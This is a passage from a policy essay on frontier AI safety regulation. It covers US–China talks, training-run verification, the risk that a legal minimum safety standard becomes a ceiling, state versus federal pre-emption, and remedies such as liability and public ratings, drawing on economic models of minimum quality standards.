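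Chinese experts seem more open to safety standards than to slowing development. At a Hong Kong forum held after Amodei and Altman published their November 30 proposals, several opposed the call to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, argued that development comes first and that restrictions should target systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). They don't speak for the government, but the measures they accept are close to a minimum safety standard, so the United States and China might agree on testing long before they agree on how fast to develop AI.

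### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On September 20 Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion. Five days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both, but called the talks an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are otherwise nearly the same.

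The announcements left out most of the details the channel would need to work. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to discuss something closer to a safety minimum by exchanging "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, they scheduled the next round for November 27 and would prepare for it through their existing trade talks.

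On November 19, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

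Trump's position is unclear. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders want regulations, while VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The chip dispute is another obstacle. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American rule, and the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

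China and the United States have so far publicly committed only to talk and to warn each other of incidents. None of these commitments requires a developer in either country to do any safety work, as Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, points out in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026). An incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

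### An agreement that both sides could check

A treaty could bind Chinese and American developers to the same minimum, and trade limits like those in the Montreal Protocol could then deal with countries that stayed out. Each side would need a way to detect cheating by the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

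*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a three-part system for monitoring AI training through chips, which are relatively easy to count. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded run could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

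Such a system could reveal a large training run that broke an agreed limit. It would be much less useful for judging the quality of safety research or detecting misuse of a model after training. A first agreement would therefore work best if it covered a few things outsiders can check, such as notice of very large training runs, a minimum testing period and access for inspectors. The two countries would also have to agree on whose inspectors may enter a data centre full of trade secrets and military work, which is probably harder than the engineering.

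### Whether foreign rivals justify a weaker minimum

American officials have argued that a country in a race should avoid heavy regulation. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too much of it "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that authoritarian governments had used AI for military and surveillance purposes. A congressional commission on China had recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Bessent argues more specifically that American laboratories need to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. If a hostile state would use a lead in AI to carry out cyberattacks, delaying the defenders would reduce safety as well as profit.

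Abiri calls the opposing policy mistake the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. He argues that this belief rests on three false assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer. In his view, when either of two rival countries deregulates, it exposes both to the same cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable systems.

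His first argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If leads are short, giving up safety to gain one achieves little, but a legislator who believes that a small lead will decide the outcome will be even more afraid of losing it. The disagreement is about whether the first country to reach some level of capability can stop others from following. If it can, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, but such a lead matters little if AI keeps spreading and followers keep catching up.

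Abiri's evidence on innovation is weaker. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, and he leaves out subsidies, cheaper batteries and many other factors when he claims that such standards "created Tesla and BYD". A rule that makes a developer wait three months does slow that developer down. His third argument is the strongest, because a country's own AI can harm its people whether or not a foreign rival lags behind.

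Rendall and colleagues argue that at most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it may not be the United States. The race could also frighten one side into war, or end with neither side in control of the AI it has built. They judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" and favour both unilateral US safety measures and cooperation. If they are wrong about China, acting alone has greater disadvantages for the United States, but the danger of losing control of its own system remains.

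Lehane takes a position between these camps. He doesn't want American rules to drive innovation overseas, but he thinks the United States needs credible standards at home to lead on international ones. He increasingly believes that compatible international standards will be necessary.

Foreign competition is a poor reason to weaken the parts of a minimum standard that cause little delay. Incident reports, audits and planted-flaw tests barely affect a lead of several months. Strong security protects that lead, since a rival that steals a model's weights catches up in a day. A developer can also stay ahead through a single testing period if its lead is longer than the delay or if its research continues during the wait.

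A rule that keeps slowing research is different, because developers lose more of their lead every month. A legislator could require a review after a year and include a power to suspend the rule if the lead over foreign rivals falls below a set level. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate how close those rivals are, so the regulator should measure the lead independently.

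## Keeping a minimum standard from becoming the maximum

Suppose company A tests its models for six months and company B for one. A new law requires three months, so B does more testing and A cuts back to three. Their safety costs are now equal, but A's models are less safe than they were. The public gains overall only if most of the danger came from B.

Doing more than the legal minimum is called overcompliance. A company may overcomply because it fears lawsuits, wants to attract cautious customers, or believes that it should. A minimum turns into a maximum when the law weakens these reasons. (A company can also keep its total effort the same and shift it towards tasks that inspectors count, which is a separate problem.)

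### How a minimum can hold safety down

A law can let a company use compliance as a defence in court. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can expect to cause $4 billion of harm if it does no testing, and that each month of testing costs $300 million and halves the expected harm. Suppose also that courts make the developer pay for all the harm it causes unless the law gives it a defence.

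| Months of testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Developer's total cost, no defence | Total cost if two months is a complete defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 600 |
| 3 | 900 | 500 | 1,400 | 900 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 250 | 1,450 | 1,200 |

The developer tests for three months without the compliance defence but only two with it, which doubles the expected harm. The defence makes the model less safe only because the legal minimum requires less testing than the developer would do under the threat of lawsuits. The defence matters less for catastrophes that would cost more than the developer's total assets. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care and not as a complete defence, so a legislator who wants to avoid this problem mainly needs to leave the defence out of the statute.

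Federal pre-emption can prevent states from requiring more than Congress does. This lowers safety if some state would have required more and Congress is slow to raise its own standard. Both conditions seem likely for AI. Illinois adopted a compulsory audit four months after New York finished its law, while Congress still had no frontier safety law in early December. The state laws already apply to any developer whose model people can use in those states, so a pre-emptive federal copy would cover few new companies and would mainly stop other states from going further.

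A minimum standard can also reduce the advantage a careful company gets from being known as safer. Suppose buyers know that company A's safety is 9 out of 10 but know nothing about company B's, so they assume it is about 5, the middle of the scale. Once a law guarantees at least 4, they assume B is somewhere between 4 and 10, or about 7. A's advantage falls from 4 points to 2 even if B has changed nothing. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003) found that an established firm may lower its quality in response to a minimum standard when it faces a newcomer that buyers know little about. This happens only if safety was already winning customers. If buyers are equally unsure about two similar firms, a minimum standard can lead both to improve.

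A company may hold back from exceeding the minimum standard because it expects the regulator to make any voluntary measure the next requirement. Suppose an extra month of testing costs $300 million a year and brings in $350 million a year from customers because no rival offers it. If the regulator requires the extra month of everyone a year later, the company has gained $50 million once and must keep paying for the testing without the extra revenue. The company has less to fear if the new requirement would cost its rivals more, and it may then want the regulator to require what it already does, as DuPont did with substitutes for CFCs.

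A leading company can also use its own practice to keep the law weak. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two firms, the better of which commits to a quality level before the regulator writes the standard. The regulator then sets a weaker standard, and the public is worse off. An earlier version, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (1998), suggests why. A minimum normally makes both firms improve, but it can't raise the quality of a leader that has already committed, so the regulator gains less by being strict. Lutz and colleagues therefore warn against long delays between passing a law and applying it. Illinois left about a year and a half between adopting its law and requiring safety plans and audits.

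Finally, laws like SB 53 that enforce a developer's own published plan give developers a reason to promise less, unless the state punishes weak promises or customers or officials reward strong ones.

### Whether a minimum pulls the best company up or down

Economists have studied how minimum standards affect firms that sell better and worse versions of the same product. The most encouraging result comes from *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991), which finds that the firm selling the better version improves it too.

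In Ronnen's model, firms first choose their quality and then compete on price. Two equally good products would lead to a price war, so one firm sells a worse product to avoid it. A minimum standard forces that firm to improve. Customers can then switch between the products more easily, which puts downward pressure on prices, and the better firm raises its quality to restore some of the quality gap. It can't restore the whole gap, so prices fall relative to quality and every customer gains.

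Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changed one assumption by having firms choose how much to produce, with prices then adjusting until everything sells. With this change, a mild minimum standard lowers the combined welfare of firms and their customers.

It would be easy to conclude that the better firm cuts its quality in Valletti's model, but it doesn't. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, work through a version in which the better firm still improves, by at most about 5.5 percent of the weaker firm's improvement. Solving their model with both kinds of competition, for the same customers and costs, gives these results:

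| | Firms compete on price | Firms compete on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of better product compared with weaker one, before the law | 5.3 times | 2.8 times |
| Better firm's improvement for each 100 units the law forces on the weaker firm | about 14 | about 4 |

The first row explains why the results differ. Firms that limit how much they sell have less reason to fear a price war, so they make their products less different from each other. That leaves less excessive difference for a minimum standard to remove. The standard makes the weaker firm spend more, but its product becomes more expensive relative to its quality, and some customers stop buying it. Both firms earn less, and these losses exceed what other customers gain.

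Neither total includes harm to outsiders. Ronnen notes that the case for minimum standards is stronger when a safer product also protects people who didn't buy it. In Valletti's model, a large enough benefit to them could turn the overall loss into a gain. Napel and Oldehaver add that a minimum standard can make it harder for firms to collude on quantities, and that this benefit may also outweigh the loss.

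AI developers partly fit both the price assumption in Ronnen's model and the quantity assumption in Valletti's. They publish prices for using their AI models and can change those prices overnight. But they have to order chips and data centres well in advance, and when computing power is scarce they can sell only as much as they have planned for. The quantity assumption is probably closer for the leading developers while computing power is short. The price assumption fits older and open-weight models better, since many companies can host them.

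#### More companies and more kinds of difference

Ronnen's result is less certain for frontier AI because the field has about five leading developers and customers choose between their models partly by style, tools and habit.

*Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) compares two models of three firms, Pezzino's own and one Carlo Scarpa published in 1998. In both, a minimum standard makes the weakest firm improve. In Scarpa's model, firms compete on price, and the middle firm improves to stay ahead of the weakest, which puts so much pressure on the best firm that it lowers its quality. In Pezzino's model, firms compete on quantity, and the best firm improves only about 1 percent as much as the weakest, while the middle firm gets slightly worse.

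Garella keeps two firms that compete on price but lets customers also prefer one brand to the other. If $m$ is the minimum, set between the two firms' qualities, and $t$ measures how strongly customers prefer their own brand, the better firm chooses a quality of

$$q = \frac{3t - m}{9t - 1}.$$

The minus sign in front of $m$ means that a higher minimum lowers the better firm's quality. Improving a product is a fixed cost, so it pays off more when a firm has more customers, and a rival that has improved its product takes some of them away. With $t = 1$ and a weaker firm whose improvements cost twice as much, the unregulated qualities are 0.356 and 0.156. A minimum of 0.25 lowers the better firm's quality to 0.344. The drop is bigger when customers are less loyal. In a later note, Garella (2004) found that even a standard slightly below the quality of the worst product on the market can make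 the leader invest less in research that would make quality cheaper.

| Model | What the better or best firm does | Total for firms and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, price (Ronnen) | Improves | Rises with a suitable minimum |
| Two firms, quantity (Valletti) | Improves slightly | Falls |
| Three firms, price (Scarpa) | Gets worse | Falls |
| Three firms, quantity (Pezzino) | Improves very slightly | Falls |
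| Two firms with different brands, price (Garella) | Gets worse | Customers may lose overall |

McCannon finds in *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation* that a minimum standard can lower the expected quality of the better product when a firm doesn't know whether its attempt to innovate will succeed.

A bigger problem for AI than the choice between price and quantity is that the firms in these models improve mostly because customers will pay for quality. That describes an AI model's reliability fairly well, but few customers will pay extra to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. If developers take precautions against catastrophe because of lawsuits, public pressure or conviction, legislators should worry more about whether a minimum standard weakens those reasons than about how developers set prices.

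### Paper mills that did more than the law required

The best evidence that enforcement can encourage overcompliance comes from American water pollution. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007) followed 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states for 168 months between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills discharged less than 40 percent of the oxygen-depleting waste their permits allowed and about 30 percent of the solids. About 1 percent of them broke a limit in a typical month.

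Mills discharged less when their state had fined another mill in the previous 12 months, even though regulators issued only 39 fines for these pollutants, averaging about $32,700. Most of the reduction came from mills that were already well below their limits.

Shimshack and Ward explain this partly by chance. Temperature, weather and the microbes that treat the waste all affect a mill's discharge, so mills need a margin of safety. About half of the violations for oxygen-depleting waste came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half the limit. After a fine on a neighbouring mill, other mills see violations as riskier and widen their margins. Cutting one pollutant also often cuts another. This explains the changes after fines, but Shimshack and Ward don't try to explain why the mills were so far below their limits to begin with.

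A legislator could create a similar incentive in AI by requiring a result that varies by chance. Suppose a model has to resist 90 percent of attacks in an unannounced test, and its score typically varies by 3 points from one test to the next. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a model that averages 90 fails half the time, while one that averages 96 fails about 2 percent of the time. A heavy fine for failing would give the developer a reason to aim for 96. A duty to test for six months gives it no reason to do more, because it can test for exactly six months. And if the developer writes its own standard, it can keep a model that averages 90 and get the same 6-point margin by promising only 84 percent.

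Regulators have to actually impose the fines. An earlier study by Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine improved compliance much more than an additional inspection did, and that nonmonetary penalties had no detectable effect. The mills in the study reported measured discharges every month. AI catastrophes are too rare to provide such regular feedback, so a regulator would have to rely on tests and small incidents.

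In some industries, many firms don't even reach the minimum. *Minimum quality standard regulation* cites one study in which about 20 percent of child care centres broke rules such as the maximum group size, and another in which 27 percent of California's nursing homes had too few staff. It also points out that economic models of minimum standards had assumed that every firm obeys them.

### How New York's law moved towards California's

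California's SB 53 became something of a ceiling for New York, although it could not bind another state. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes, which the legislature made early the next year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, records most of the differences between the earlier and final texts.

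| Subject | Earlier text | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Required | Developer only discloses whether it used any | Weaker |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No protection in this law | Weaker |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release | No explicit ban | Weaker |
| Which developers | Based on training cost, with a lower line for small models copied from larger ones | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | Different, and misses cheap models from small companies |
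| Size of a catastrophe | 100 people | 50 people | Stronger |
| Loss of control | Not listed | Listed | Stronger |

The two stronger provisions also came from California, so copying strengthened New York's law in some places and weakened it in others. The losses seem larger than the gains if the goal is to equalize safety costs, because outside evaluation and a ban on dangerous releases would have required developers to do things that their own plans might not include.

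It is hard to say how much of this California caused, because New York's legislators had other reasons to retreat. CSIS reports fierce opposition to requiring outside evaluators, and California's own legislators had added such a requirement in July 2025 and then removed it. The month Hochul signed, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Illinois later used the same template but kept a compulsory audit, so the first law didn't set the maximum for every state that followed.

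CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law. It thinks the states' experiments should inform a federal law. For example, Congress could learn from Illinois's audits, but only if it lets the states keep experimenting until the first audits are complete.

### What the federal proposals would do to stricter rules

In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would pre-empt existing and future state AI laws, according to CSIS. If Congress passed such a law with few duties of its own, it would immediately lower safety requirements and prevent states from raising them later.

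OpenAI's June blueprint would have Congress pre-empt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", but it offered more in return, including audits and whistleblower protection. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi writes that this could be the least that someone worried about AI catastrophe might accept, if the details were good.

He has several doubts about the deal. The state laws are already compromises, and Congress would probably weaken them further, so the first offer may turn out to be the best one. The federal government might not enforce the law, or might enforce it selectively. Congress might also never return to the subject, perhaps because it believed it had solved the problem.

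Thezvi would accept pre-emption of state provisions that duplicate federal ones, but is much more worried about pre-emption of everything that concerns frontier risk. For example, if Congress required an annual audit, narrow pre-emption would stop New York from requiring a second audit of the same things. Broad pre-emption would also stop New York from banning a dangerous release, even if the federal law didn't address such releases.

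A draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, started an argument over federal pre-emption of state AI laws around the same time. Trahan's and Amodei's later proposals would allow stricter state laws. In September, OpenAI asked states to keep raising their standards until Congress acts, but the request left open what Congress should do to those standards afterwards.

### Trading liability protection for outside assessment

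*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers who volunteer. The government would authorize and supervise several of these bodies, which would check that a developer met a "heightened standard of care". In return for certification, the developer could not be sued under tort law by people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model.

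The protection is narrower than a complete defence. It would not change civil rights or consumer protection law, and it concerns what customers do with a model, so it might not cover a model that caused harm without anyone misusing it. Ball wants the protection to persuade companies to accept more oversight than they have now, and thinks private bodies could keep up with AI better than a central regulator.

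A certificate could still become a maximum for precautions against misuse. A certified developer would have less reason to pay for any safeguard that its certifier didn't require, as in the example with two months of testing. Certifiers might also relax their requirements to compete for clients. Ball's proposal includes measures to prevent this, and the government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority, but only if it noticed the problem. And because joining is voluntary, the scheme wouldn't equalize costs between a developer that joined and one that preferred to risk lawsuits.

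An earlier version of California's SB 813 offered a similar trade. OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, rules out "blanket" protection from liability, according to thezvi, though that wording would permit partial protection. If legislators offer some protection, it should end when the certificate expires, so that developers have to keep meeting new standards to keep it. It should also not apply to a developer that hid a known danger.

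### How to tell whether a developer has cut back to match the law

If a developer replaced a strict commitment with a weaker one copied from a statute, that would be fairly direct evidence that the minimum had become its maximum. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but this is not a clear example. SB 53 doesn't require a pause, and Anthropic's new policy depends on whether rivals are close behind, so competition explains the change better.

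The duty to publish and justify material changes to a safety plan makes such cuts easier to find. A regulator should keep every version of the plan and compare each one with the company's voluntary policies. If the company cuts those policies back towards the legally required plan, the regulator should check whether staff, tests and release dates have changed too, because the company might have dropped a promise but kept doing the work.

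### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revision | Outdated minimum | Repeated lobbying, which can also weaken the rule |
| Standard tied to best current practice | Minimum far below what leaders do | Leaders may hold back or hide what they do |
| Room for stricter state rules | Pre-emption | Duplicate or conflicting duties |
| Liability above the minimum | Compliance as a complete defence | Lawsuits and uncertainty for careful companies |
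| Public ratings | Loss of credit for standing out | Paying for good tests, and gaming of bad ones |

A revision date does little by itself if the legislature can ignore it. The law could instead let a regulator raise the standard every year, within limits, and require the regulator to explain publicly if it doesn't. Companies would know when to expect changes, but they would be less certain what requirements an expensive model will have to meet once it is ready.

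Tying the standard to the best developer's practice is the fastest way to raise it, but it penalizes that developer for improving. The regulator can reduce this problem by using the second-best developer's level instead. If five developers score 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, the standard would be 7, and the leader could go from 9 to 10 without raising its own requirement. With few developers, however, they could all agree to hold back. The regulator would also need to check that the leading practice works, or it might force every developer to adopt an expensive practice that doesn't improve safety.

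Letting states set stricter rules allows one state to try a rule before the whole country has to adopt it. Developers would object that ten states could demand ten audits. Congress can reduce that cost by writing common definitions and forms and requiring states to accept a federal audit for whatever it covers, while still letting them require higher levels of safety. If Congress insists on broad pre-emption, it should set an end date. The bipartisan draft that Roll Call reported in June would have limited pre-emption to three years, which would at least make Congress return to the subject.

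Keeping developers liable for harm even when they meet the minimum standard gives them a reason to deal with dangers that they know about and the regulator doesn't. In the earlier example, liability makes a third month of testing worthwhile. But it also means that a careful company can lose an expensive case because the jury judges its decisions with hindsight. A court could take compliance into account without treating it as decisive, and the law could require developers to carry insurance so that a small company can't avoid paying damages by going bankrupt. Insurance would be a heavy fixed cost for a startup, though.

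Public ratings help customers and employees see which developers do more than the law requires. The ratings need a scale that continues above the legal minimum, since a certificate that only says "compliant" would not distinguish a developer that barely meets the minimum from one that far exceeds it. CSIS cites several ratings by private groups. A tracker of promises that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul gave Anthropic a B− and other leading developers a C or worse. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Reports are easier to rate than safety, so a company could improve its grade by writing more. To rate safety itself, raters would need access to models and records, which costs money and exposes trade secrets.

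The least expensive way to keep a minimum standard from becoming the maximum is to leave a compliance defence and broad pre-emption out of the bill. This requires no new agency, and it lets people sue companies that meet the minimum and lets states set stricter rules while officials learn whether the minimum is high enough. If a company will support the bill only with one of these clauses, the legislator should ask in exchange for duties well beyond current practice, because the minimum may not rise again for years.
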